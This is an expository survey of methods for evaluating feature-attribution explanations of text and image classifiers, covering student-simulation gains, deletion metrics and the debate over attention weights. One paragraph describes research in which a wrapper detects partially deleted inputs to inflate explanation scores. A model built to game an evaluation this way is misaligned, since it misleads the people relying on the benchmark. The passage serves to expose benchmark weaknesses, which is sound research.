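Good highlights score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. Suppose a teacher predicts with 95% probability that a review is negative. If removing the highlighted words lowers that probability to 55%, comprehensiveness is 0.40. If keeping only those words lowers it to 90%, sufficiency is 0.05.

Pruthi and colleagues calculated both scores for the methods that they had ranked with students.

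| Highlights | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Average gain with students |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.32 | +0.7 |
| Attention weights | 0.11 | 0.28 | +2.2 |
| Layer conductance | 0.11 | 0.24 | +1.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.17 | +1.4 |
| Gradient norm | 0.25 | 0.11 | +0.4 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.06 | +0.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.39 | 0.06 | +0.7 |
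| Random tokens | 0.29 | 0.04 | +0.1 |
| Trivial explanation | 0.29 | 0.04 | −2.1 |

LIME ranks first on both deletion scores. The average Kendall's τ between the student rankings and the two deletion rankings is 0.39, which Pruthi and colleagues call moderate. The τ between the two deletion rankings is 0.61.

Much of the disagreement comes from LIME. The order of the seven methods in the main table has a τ of 0.43 with comprehensiveness, which rises to 0.73 when LIME is excluded. Attention weights, integrated gradients and layer conductance do well on both kinds of test, and gradient × input does badly on both.

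LIME scores words by deleting them and recording the teacher's outputs. Deletion tests work the same way, which gives LIME an advantage much like the one critics suspect attention has with attention-regularized students. Pruthi and colleagues explain LIME's first place this way. Their explanation is convincing up to a point, but LIME's result still has some value. If "the words the teacher relied on" means the words whose removal would change its output, LIME is the method designed to find them.

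But a review with words missing is no longer an ordinary review. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can exploit this difference to inflate its explanations' scores. They trained a detector to recognize whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words or is missing them, and wrapped it around a classifier. Complete reviews go to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations for them stay the same. If the highlighted words are missing, the wrapper outputs zero confidence in the predicted class. If only they remain, it outputs full confidence. On a set of movie reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. Random highlights reached 0.65 with the wrapper, far above LIME's 0.38 without it.

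The experiment proves that the scores depend on how a model behaves on inputs unlike ordinary reviews. Nobody suspects an ordinary BERT classifier of containing such a wrapper, but two models without one may still differ in that behavior for no interesting reason. In Hsia and colleagues' results without the wrapper, integrated gradients has higher comprehensiveness than attention weights (0.26 against 0.18). Pruthi and colleagues found the opposite order on IMDb (0.17 for integrated gradients against 0.28 for attention weights).

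DeYoung and colleagues also measured plausibility, by checking whether the tokens people marked ranked near the top of each method's scores. On movie reviews, attention weights agreed best with people, at 0.417, compared with 0.385 for simple gradients, 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. But LIME was first on both deletion scores. Attention was the most plausible method on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six.

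This again raises the possibility that a gain comes from learning the task. Attention weights rank first both in helping students and in agreement with people, but not in deletion tests. Human highlights seem to fit the same pattern. They improved a student's score by 6.0 points, but *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that they do not necessarily have good sufficiency and comprehensiveness when tested on trained models. However, plausibility does not fully explain how much students learn. On the movie reviews in ERASER, simple gradients are far more plausible than LIME, but on average students learned no more from gradient norm or gradient × input than from LIME.

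### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention's first place was also surprising because many researchers had by then concluded that attention weights are poor explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) had tested attention weights, mostly in LSTM classifiers, for two properties expected of faithful weights.

Faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. For an LSTM on IMDb, Kendall's τ was only 0.37 between attention weights and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention weights and the effect of leaving out a word. In a simpler model, which processed each word separately before averaging, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the LSTM's agreement is lower because it mixes information from neighboring words into each position before applying attention, so a large weight on a position is not necessarily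 a large weight on the word there.

Different attention weights should also lead to different outputs, but often they did not. One negative review scored 0.01 for positive sentiment while most of the attention was on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that favored "was" and produced the same score. The two words could not both be the main reason for the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the second experiment, in which Jain and Wallace had altered the weights of one review at a time without changing the rest of the model. An average IMDb review has 179 weights, which the classifier reduces to a single number, so we should expect many settings to give the same result. They argued that a real rival explanation must come from a trained model that produces its weights consistently. They also argued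 that attention need only offer *an* explanation, and that the existence of others does not refute it.

Their own test comes close to teaching a student. They built a simple network that sees each word without its context and made it combine the words using weights supplied from outside. On IMDb, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the trained LSTM's attention weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. When the network learned its own weights, it scored 0.888. The LSTM's attention evidently contained useful information about the words. But the simple network also received the weights at test time, so they could have leaked the LSTM's prediction for the review. Pruthi and colleagues later designed their measure to avoid this flaw.

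In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that the debate over attention overlooked a simpler option for developers who want to know which input words mattered. Methods such as gradient × input and integrated gradients are made for that purpose and follow the computation from the words to the output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle. Attention weights are easy to access, but this is no great advantage because one line of code computes a gradient. Bastings and Filippova also cite earlier work by Pruthi, who led the study behind attention's best result, and other colleagues. They showed how misleading attention can be by training models to put little attention on words that the models demonstrably relied on.

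Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, moved the argument from experiments to algebra. They analyzed a classifier with one attention layer, whose output is

$$f(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\alpha_t^{(i)}\,W^{(i)}v_t^{(i)}.$$

Here K is the number of heads, $\alpha_t^{(i)}$ is the weight that head i gives to token t, $v_t^{(i)}$ is the information it takes from that token, and $W^{(i)}$ is the final layer that turns this information into evidence for or against a positive review. A token's contribution depends on the whole product, but an attention map shows only the weight, so a token with a large weight may contribute almost nothing or even count against the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more insight than attention weights, although real transformers are much more complicated than their model. They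 also cite a 2022 survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, *Is Attention Explanation?*, for the view that whether attention counts as an explanation depends heavily on the task, and that attention is more informative about syntax.

Recent work on language models mostly tries to make attention a better attribution method. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives each attention head a coefficient, because only some heads point to the relevant parts of a text. It fits the coefficients once so that the weighted attention predicts the effect of deleting passages, then applies them to new texts. Its scores are about as reliable as those of methods that perform many deletions for each text, and they take a fraction of the computation. A plain average over heads was often quite inaccurate.

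Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, restore the factors that an attention map leaves out. Their score for token j at position i is

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j),$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the vector that the layer takes from token j and $o_i$ is the layer's output. The score is low if the vector is short or points away from the output, however large the attention weight. In deletion tests on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these contribution weights did best among four attention-based measures and raw attention weights did worst. Raw attention did worst even though the tests never deleted the first token of a text or others like it, which draw much of the attention but contribute very little to the output.

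The doubts about missing tokens also apply to these deletion tests, and nobody involved used a student model to check the results. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the dispute as unresolved, and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers that read a whole text at once, as Pruthi and colleagues' BERT teacher does. Its experiments shift 16 to 24% of the attention in text-generating models and test whether their behavior changes in the predicted direction.

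## How the ranking changes with the student, the training data and the settings

Attention weights ranked first with most students in the main experiment, but the order below them varied by student. To measure how much the rankings varied, Pruthi and colleagues compared seven *setups*, each pairing one student with one teaching method. They ranked the explanations in each setup at two training budgets, averaged each explanation's two ranks, and calculated Kendall's τ between every pair of setups.

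Averaged ranks often tie, and the simple formula for τ makes no allowance for ties. The usual correction counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement and shrinks the denominator:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(P-t_1)(P-t_2)}}.$$

P is the number of pairs, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of pairs that tie in the first and the second ranking.

The published values are above the diagonal in the table. Recalculating several of them from the printed ranks shows that they cover ten rows: the seven attribution methods, random highlights, the trivial explanation and no explanation. Including the last three usually raises the agreement, because they rank near the bottom in most setups. The values below the diagonal, recalculated from the same ranks, cover only the seven attribution methods. AR stands for attention regularization and MTL for multitask learning.

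| | BERT-base, AR | BERT-large, AR | LSTM with attention, AR | BERT-base, MTL | BERT-large, MTL | LSTM with attention, MTL | LSTM, MTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, AR | | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| BERT-large, AR | 0.75 | | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| LSTM with attention, AR | 0.55 | 0.25 | | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| BERT-base, MTL | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
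| BERT-large, MTL | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.35 | | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| LSTM with attention, MTL | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.35 | | 0.57 |
| LSTM, MTL | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.65 | |

Averages over parts of this table show what happens when only the teaching method or only the student changes.

| What changes | Pairs of setups | Average τ, published | Average τ, seven methods only |
|---|---|---|---|
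| Teaching method, same student | 3 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Student, attention regularization | 3 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Student, multitask learning | 6 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Any of these | 21 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Pruthi and colleagues call this high agreement. An average of 0.43 means that two setups typically put about 14 of the 21 pairs of methods in the same order and five in the opposite order, with ties in the other two. The lowest published value, 0.28, is for BERT-large and the plain LSTM under multitask learning. Without the controls, that value falls to 0.05, with the two students agreeing on ten pairs and disagreeing on nine, about what unrelated rankings would produce.

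### DeepLIFT comes second or last

The next table gives each method's place among the seven, based on the same averaged ranks. Tied methods share the average of their places.

| | BERT-base, AR | BERT-large, AR | LSTM with attention, AR | BERT-base, MTL | BERT-large, MTL | LSTM with attention, MTL | LSTM, MTL | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
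| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Layer conductance | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 4 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Gradient norm | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Gradient × input | 6.5 | 5 | 7 | 3.5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5.9 |

Attention weights, integrated gradients and layer conductance rank above the other four methods fairly consistently. Across all setups, they score higher in 76 of the 84 pairwise comparisons with those methods. The order among the three depends on the student. Layer conductance narrowly beats attention weights with the plain LSTM, and with the LSTM with attention under attention regularization, but it comes fifth with both BERT students under multitask learning.

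The other four methods have no consistent order. DeepLIFT's rank changes the most. With BERT-large, it ties for second under attention regularization and is alone in second under multitask learning. With BERT-base under multitask learning, it ties with the trivial explanation for last of the ten rows. At 4,000 reviews, its highlights raised BERT-large's agreement with the teacher from 93.7% to 94.8% but lowered BERT-base's from 93.6% to 92.0%. One bad training run could have caused that drop, but DeepLIFT is also last of the seven methods at 8,000 reviews.

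Both students learned from the same teacher, and DeepLIFT scores tokens without using the student. The highlights' faithfulness to the teacher therefore can't explain why they helped one student and hurt the other. A simulation gain depends on how well the highlights suit the student as well as how much they reveal about the teacher.

LIME's rank depends on the teaching method. For both BERT students, it ranks last or ties for last under attention regularization but ties for third under multitask learning. Noisy highlights could explain the difference, because attention regularization trains the student to attend even to irrelevant highlights, while multitask learning only trains it to predict where the highlights are.

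### Gains from having a second task

Much of the plain LSTM's improvement at 4,000 reviews came from the labeling task itself, since random highlights alone raised its simulation accuracy by 4.7 points.

Pruthi and colleagues write that trivial explanations do not outperform the control, and take this as confirmation that such explanations can't game their measure. Their own figures support the claim in 11 of 14 cases. In the other three, the trivial explanation beat the control, by 0.2 points for BERT-large with 8,000 reviews under multitask learning and by 6.3 and 0.6 points for the plain LSTM at the two budgets. At 4,000 reviews, the trivial explanation helped the plain LSTM more than four of the seven real methods did. Keeping explanations out of the test prevents a student from decoding the label from the marks, but the student can still benefit from a useless second task.

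The plain LSTM's accuracy was also still easy to improve. Doubling the number of reviews from 4,000 to 8,000 raised its accuracy without highlights by 14 points, from 71.1% to 85.1%. Random highlights raised it by about a third as much as the extra 4,000 reviews did.

At 4,000 reviews under multitask learning, random highlights also helped the other three students, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Most of the methods' gains were small too. With BERT-base, attention weights beat random highlights by 1.9 points, and no other method beat random highlights by more than 0.4. With BERT-large, gradient norm and gradient × input did 0.5 and 0.8 points worse than random highlights. Far fewer methods appear to help when measured against random highlights, but the order of the methods stays the same.

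Larger models can also benefit from meaningless explanations. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. An ensemble of other models supplied the ratings and written reasons for them. Training on the reasons as well as the ratings reduced the error on new conversations in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating scale. But replacing the reasons with some kinds of random word sequences, drawn from the same vocabulary, also gave better results than training on ratings alone. Shah and colleagues suggest that such structured noise acts as a regularizer, which keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely.

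With attention regularization, unlike multitask learning, random highlights never helped by more than 0.1 points, and they lowered BERT-base's score by 0.9 points at 1,000 reviews. The no-explanation control is therefore a reasonable baseline for attention regularization, but multitask learning should be compared with random highlights.

### Hyperparameters of the student

Students with the same architecture and teaching method can still differ in their *hyperparameters*, the settings that training does not adjust. Pruthi and colleagues varied four of these for the LSTM with attention: the embedding size, the hidden state size, the number of reviews processed at once, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They drew four combinations at random. For each combination, they trained students on 4,000 reviews under multitask learning and on 2,000 under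 attention regularization, then averaged each attribution method's two ranks.

| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Configuration 3 | Configuration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Layer conductance | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Gradient norm | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| LIME | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
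| Gradient × input | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| None (control) | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

They report an average τ of 0.95 over these four configurations and the default one from the main experiment, and conclude that hyperparameters hardly matter. The printed ranks don't reproduce that number. The eight rows make 28 pairs. Configurations 1 and 2 agree on 22 of them and disagree on two, the order of layer conductance relative to integrated gradients and to attention weights. Each configuration also has two ties, so

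$$\tau=\frac{22-2}{\sqrt{(28-2)(28-2)}}=\frac{20}{26}=0.77.$$

Across the six pairs of the four configurations, τ ranges from 0.49 to 0.87 and averages 0.66. The default configuration adds four more pairs, but even if it agreed perfectly with the others, the average would reach only (6 × 0.66 + 4)/10 = 0.80. Pruthi and colleagues print only their average, which they may have calculated differently, for example from unrounded accuracies or with another treatment of ties. On the printed ranks, the configurations agree about as closely as students do under attention regularization, where the published agreement is 0.65.

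The test still supports the broader conclusion. Attention weights and integrated gradients never average worse than 3.5, and the control is last or tied for last every time. But each of the three methods in the upper group ranks first, or ties for first, in at least one configuration, so the best of them for this LSTM depends on settings unrelated to explanations.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. In configuration 3 under multitask learning, all seven methods score between 84.7% and 85.3%, and the control scores 84.6%. A change of a few tenths of a point could move a method from the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

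### The share of highlighted tokens

All results so far come from highlighting 10% of the tokens. To see whether this choice matters, Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT-base on 2,000 reviews with 5, 10, 20 and 40% of the tokens highlighted. They left out DeepLIFT. The table gives gains over the student without explanations, which reached 92.6%.

| | AR, 5% | AR, 10% | AR, 20% | AR, 40% | MTL, 5% | MTL, 10% | MTL, 20% | MTL, 40% |
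|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.7 | +2.0 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +2.3 |
| Integrated gradients | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Layer conductance | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| LIME | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Gradient norm | +0.2 | −0.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
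| Gradient × input | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 |

Attention weights rank first in every column. Integrated gradients ranks second in every column except multitask learning with 40% highlighted, where it ranks fourth.

However, attention's lead depends heavily on the share of tokens highlighted. At 5%, attention weights are only 0.6 points ahead of integrated gradients under either teaching method. At 40%, the lead is 1.5 points under attention regularization and 2.8 under multitask learning. Integrated gradients is most useful at 5%, or 15 tokens of a 300-token review, and adding more tokens either leaves its gain unchanged or reduces it. The tokens in the middle of attention's ranking still seem to help the student, while those in the middle of integrated gradients' ranking dilute the good ones.

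Highlighting also discards the differences between scores. To measure the effect, Pruthi and colleagues gave students all of the teacher's attention weights instead of the top 10% of tokens. This added a statistically significant 0.9 points with 500 reviews, but only 0.1 points with 2,000. They ran this comparison only for attention weights, so it doesn't show whether another method would gain more from full scores.

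### The training budget

Each movie-review setup has two data budgets, one twice as large as the other. The rankings of the seven methods at the two budgets have an average τ of 0.68 over the seven setups, so doubling the data reorders the methods somewhat less than changing the teaching method (0.57) or the student (0.52 and 0.37). τ varies widely between setups. For the LSTM with attention, it is 0.92 under multitask learning but only 0.39 under attention regularization, where DeepLIFT falls from fourth place with 1,000 reviews to last with 2,000.

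The question-answering experiment covers a much wider range of budgets, but it can't rank methods because it uses only one kind of explanation. The teacher was SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, trained on questions from the Natural Questions dataset to give both an answer and the links between phrases in the question and phrases in the passage. The student was BERT-base, which learned through either attention regularization or the loss designed for such links, called the alignment loss in the table. The scores are F1 against the teacher's answers.

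| Explanations in training | 250 examples | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25.0 | 37.7 | 52.6 | 61.6 |
| Links, attention regularization | 27.6 | 42.8 | 54.4 | 62.3 |
| Links, alignment loss | 32.9 | 46.9 | 55.5 | 62.2 |
| Best gain | +7.9 | +9.2 | +2.9 | +0.7 |

The gain first rises with the budget, reaching 9.2 points at 1,000 examples, although Pruthi and colleagues describe it as shrinking as the budget grows. Attention regularization follows the same pattern, with its gain rising from 2.6 points at 250 examples to 5.1 at 1,000. A student with very few examples may not know the task well enough to make full use of the explanations.

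The benefit can also be measured in extra training examples. By interpolation between the control's scores on a logarithmic scale of data size, 250 examples with links help as much as about 590 without, 1,000 as much as about 2,350, and 4,000 as much as about 6,250. This is like multiplying the data by about 2.4 at the two smaller sizes and by 1.6 at 4,000. The alignment loss led by more than five points at 250 examples, but the two losses are 0.1 points apart at 16,000. Ranking attribution methods at a data size where explanations no longer help would produce an order that is mostly noise.

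The pattern is less clear for movie reviews. Under multitask learning, doubling the budget reduced the gain from attention weights for all four students. Under attention regularization, however, the gain rose from 2.4 to 2.6 points with BERT-base and from 1.4 to 2.4 with BERT-large. The gain from attention also grew with more data in some later experiments.

### Students that learn from a prompt

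A large language model can act as a student without training, by reading examples of the teacher's decisions in its prompt. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six text classification datasets. Each prompt contained 20 texts with the teacher's outputs and, in the version with attributions, scores for the words. The student then had to predict the teacher's output for 20 further texts without explanations. The teacher had misclassified half of the texts, so a student that always gave the true label would score 50%.

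One experiment used the language model Qwen-3.5-9B as the student and compared ten attribution methods based on gradients or on altering the input, but did not include attention weights. LIME, which does poorly with most trained students, came first, but its average lead over the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. None of the 45 differences between pairs of methods was statistically significant. A lack of data probably doesn't explain this, since the experiment included about 10,000 predictions for each method.

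Whether LIME's attributions helped or hurt depended on the student. With them, Qwen did significantly better than with the teacher's outputs alone, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 showed no significant difference, and Llama-3.1-8B did significantly worse. Poché and colleagues note that Llama was the weakest of the four models and that one could dismiss its result for that reason.

They attribute the small gains to the students already knowing the task and mostly doing it instead of imitating the teacher. On IMDb, all four models gave the true sentiment more than 90% of the time when given the class names but no examples. They agreed with the teacher on only 45 to 53% of the reviews whatever the prompt contained, close to the 50% that a perfect judge of sentiment would get. The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helps less.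 In an experiment with another type of explanation, one that describes the concepts a classifier uses, an explicit instruction to imitate the classifier generally lowered agreement.

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the student can't answer from its own knowledge alone. But this brings back leakage, even though the student sees explanations only during training. In the experiments on concepts, Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose explanation just names the predicted class. This explanation contains nothing about how the teacher decides, but the student can learn from it which profession or emotion each anonymous label stands for. The baseline scored higher than every other concept method, and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. A trivial explanation is therefore harmless during training only if the student can't learn anything from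 it that it needs at test time.

These students differ from Pruthi and colleagues' in that they have more prior knowledge, are given only 20 examples and learn without any change to their parameters. The results don't show which difference matters most, but they suggest that a ranking from trained students may not apply to prompted ones. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also suggests this, since it found that scores from trained students correlated weakly or negatively with scores from language-model judges for attributions put into words with a fixed template.

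### What an average conceals

Pruthi and colleagues accept that the ranking of explanations may depend on the student. They advise averaging results over a diverse set of students, budgets and teaching methods and, where possible, checking the results with the people who will use the explanations. Averaging reduces noise and makes it harder for researchers to pick a student that gives their own method an advantage.

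Averaging gains across students gives the most weight to the student with the largest gains. At the smaller budgets (1,000 reviews for attention regularization and 4,000 for multitask learning), DeepLIFT's average gain over the seven setups is 1.1 points, the lowest of all the methods. Without the plain LSTM, its average falls to 0.6 points, but it moves up to fourth place because the plain LSTM gained so much from every other method. Most of those gains came from having a second task at all.

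Averaging ranks instead of gains gives every setup the same weight, but it treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of two points. It also hides how much a method's rank varies. DeepLIFT's average rank among the seven methods is 4.7, not far from the 4.0 expected from random ranking, but with BERT-large it ranked second or tied for second under both teaching methods.

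## Gradients and attention compared on reviews, images and translation quality

Pruthi and colleagues ranked seven attribution methods for a single teacher, so attention's first place might be specific to that model or to movie reviews. Fernandes and colleagues, whose team includes Pruthi, ran a similar comparison with three other teachers, which judged movie reviews, photographs and machine translations. They mainly wanted to train a new explainer, and they compared it with five *fixed* explainers, which stay the same while the student trains: gradient norm, gradient × input, integrated gradients and two versions of attention. One version averages the attention heads of all layers, and the other only those of the last layer.

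| | Movie reviews | Images | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | IMDb | CIFAR-100 | MLQE-PE |
| Teacher | ELECTRA (small) | Vision transformer (base) | XLM-R (base) |
| Attention heads | 48 | 144 | 144 |
| Teacher's score on the task | 91% accuracy | 89% accuracy | 0.63 correlation with experts |
| Training budgets | 500, 1,000, 2,000 | 2,250, 4,500, 9,000 | 2,100, 4,200, 8,400 |

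ELECTRA is a relative of BERT. The vision transformer cuts each picture into 196 square patches and treats them like text tokens, so its attention weights score patches instead of pixels. XLM-R, a multilingual model, reads a sentence together with its machine translation and predicts how highly experts would rate the translation. Simulation accuracy doesn't apply to XLM-R because its output is a number, not a class, so Fernandes and colleagues used the Pearson correlation between the student's scores and the teacher's. This is 1 if the scores fall on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

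On the review task, students learned from texts the teacher had not trained on. On the other two tasks, they learned from 5, 10 or 20% of the teacher's training data, where its outputs were probably closer to the correct answers than on new inputs.

For each explainer and budget, Fernandes and colleagues trained five students with different random seeds. They report the median and the interquartile range, which for five students normally runs from the second-lowest result to the second-highest. They count an explainer as better than the no-explanation control if its range lies entirely above the control's. This test is lenient, because an explainer would pass about 10% of the time even if explanations had no effect. In that case, there would be 252 equally likely ways to interleave the two groups' ranked results, and 26 of them would pass.

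### A ranking that nearly reverses with more reviews

The table gives median simulation accuracy on IMDb in percent, with the interquartile range in parentheses.

| Explanations in training | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 81.72 (81.24 to 81.75) | 83.44 (83.36 to 83.63) | 84.84 (84.80 to 84.88) |
| Gradient norm | 81.66 (81.32 to 82.00) | 82.98 (82.72 to 83.08) | 84.78 (84.96 to 85.08) |
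| Gradient × input | 84.83 (84.79 to 84.88) | 81.15 (80.95 to 81.36) | 83.84 (83.59 to 84.99) |
| Integrated gradients | 82.99 (82.59 to 82.99) | 81.79 (81.72 to 81.87) | 84.20 (84.03 to 85.03) |
| Attention, all layers | 83.00 (82.60 to 83.00) | 85.72 (85.72 to 86.23) | 90.08 (89.72 to 90.11) |
| Attention, last layer | 80.91 (79.99 to 81.07) | 83.15 (82.91 to 83.51) | 91.47 (91.39 to 91.56) |

Only all-layer attention helps at every budget. Its gain grows from 1.3 points at 500 reviews to 2.3 at 1,000 and 5.2 at 2,000, whereas the gains in question answering shrank at the larger budgets. Last-layer attention changes even more, from a loss of 0.8 points at 500 reviews to a gain of 6.6 at 2,000. Gradient × input has the largest gain at 500 reviews (3.1 points) but the largest loss at 1,000 (2.3 points). The ranking of the five explainers largely reverses between 500 and 2,000 reviews (Kendall's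 τ = −0.6) but changes little between 1,000 and 2,000 (τ = 0.8).

Some of the printed numbers look wrong. The median for gradient norm at 2,000 reviews lies outside its own interquartile range, which is impossible. Almost all the other accuracies are consistent with a test set of 2,500 reviews, which would give multiples of 0.04, if the last digit was sometimes cut off instead of rounded (83.63 for 83.64, for example). After correcting for this, gradient × input at 500 reviews has the same median and quartiles as the control at 2,000. Integrated gradients and all-layer attention also match each other at 500 reviews, and last-layer attention at 2,000 matches a version of attention with learned head weights at 500.

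One such match could be chance, but three in a small table suggest copying errors. The suspect entries include the two most surprising results, the early gain from gradient × input and the late gain from last-layer attention. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that gradient explanations help only when data is very scarce, but both gains behind this conclusion are suspect. The gains of 2.3 and 5.2 points from all-layer attention are not among the suspect entries.

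The results at 2,000 reviews can be compared directly with the earlier study's, because one of its students also learned from 2,000 IMDb reviews through attention regularization.

| | Pruthi and colleagues, BERT-base | Fernandes and colleagues, ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Control accuracy | 92.6 | 84.8 |
| Gain, attention | +2.6 | +5.2 (all layers), +6.6 (last layer) |
| Gain, integrated gradients | +1.0 | −0.6 |
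| Gain, gradient norm | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gain, gradient × input | −0.4 | −1.0 |

The two rankings differ only in the positions of integrated gradients and gradient norm. Attention's gains are larger with ELECTRA, but the ELECTRA control also had more room to improve. Last-layer attention removed 44% of the control's disagreements with the ELECTRA teacher, compared with 35% for attention in the earlier study.

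These students, too, may have learned to classify sentiment rather than to imitate the teacher, since a student that classified every review correctly would agree with the ELECTRA teacher on 91% of them. Among the fixed explainers, only last-layer attention at 2,000 reviews produced higher agreement, and the difference is smaller than the rounding error in the 91% figure.

### Small gains on images

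On CIFAR-100, where the teacher sorts pictures into 100 classes such as butterfly and television, the explainers differ much less.

| Explanations in training | 2,250 images | 4,500 images | 9,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 81.16 (80.98 to 81.26) | 84.02 (83.98 to 84.24) | 85.20 (85.17 to 85.26) |
| Gradient norm | 80.97 (80.91 to 81.10) | 83.98 (83.81 to 84.23) | 85.13 (84.97 to 85.50) |
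| Gradient × input | 80.93 (80.82 to 81.04) | 83.99 (83.98 to 84.13) | 85.33 (84.85 to 85.35) |
| Integrated gradients | 80.22 (80.17 to 80.35) | 83.44 (83.25 to 83.44) | 84.99 (84.76 to 85.22) |
| Attention, all layers | 82.53 (82.53 to 82.62) | 84.81 (84.74 to 84.92) | 85.92 (85.78 to 85.94) |
| Attention, last layer | 82.34 (82.30 to 82.60) | 84.65 (84.56 to 84.81) | 85.31 (84.84 to 85.31) |

All-layer attention ranks first at every budget, with gains over the control of 1.4 points at 2,250 images, 0.8 at 4,500 and 0.7 at 9,000. With its explanations, 2,250 images help about as much as 3,100 without them, and 4,500 about as much as 7,200, estimated by interpolating between the control's scores. Last-layer attention is almost as good at the two smaller budgets but adds only 0.1 points at 9,000 images.

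Gradient norm and gradient × input stay within 0.3 points of the control. Gradient × input is slightly above the control at 9,000 images, by too little to matter, although Fernandes and colleagues write that gradient explanations always lower agreement on this task. Integrated gradients ranks last at every budget, and its whole range lies below the control's at the two smaller ones.

### Gradient norm does best on translation quality

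The third task changes the order of the gradient methods. The scores are correlations with the teacher.

| Explanations in training | 2,100 translations | 4,200 translations | 8,400 translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.7457 (0.7366 to 0.7528) | 0.7719 (0.7660 to 0.7802) | 0.7891 (0.7860 to 0.7964) |
| Gradient norm | 0.8065 (0.8038 to 0.8268) | 0.8535 (0.7117 to 0.8544) | 0.8638 (0.8411 to 0.8657) |
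| Gradient × input | 0.6846 (0.6781 to 0.6894) | 0.6922 (0.6885 to 0.6965) | 0.7141 (0.7136 to 0.7147) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6686 (0.6677 to 0.6694) | 0.7086 (0.6994 to 0.7101) | 0.7036 (0.6976 to 0.7037) |
| Attention, all layers | 0.8120 (0.7955 to 0.8125) | 0.8193 (0.8186 to 0.8280) | 0.8467 (0.8464 to 0.8521) |
| Attention, last layer | 0.7486 (0.7484 to 0.7534) | 0.7720 (0.7672 to 0.7726) | 0.7798 (0.7717 to 0.7814) |

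All-layer attention narrowly ranks first at 2,100 translations, and gradient norm ranks first at the two larger budgets. With either method, students trained on 2,100 explained translations match the teacher better than a control student trained on 8,400. Gradient × input and integrated gradients make the match considerably worse, and last-layer attention makes almost no difference.

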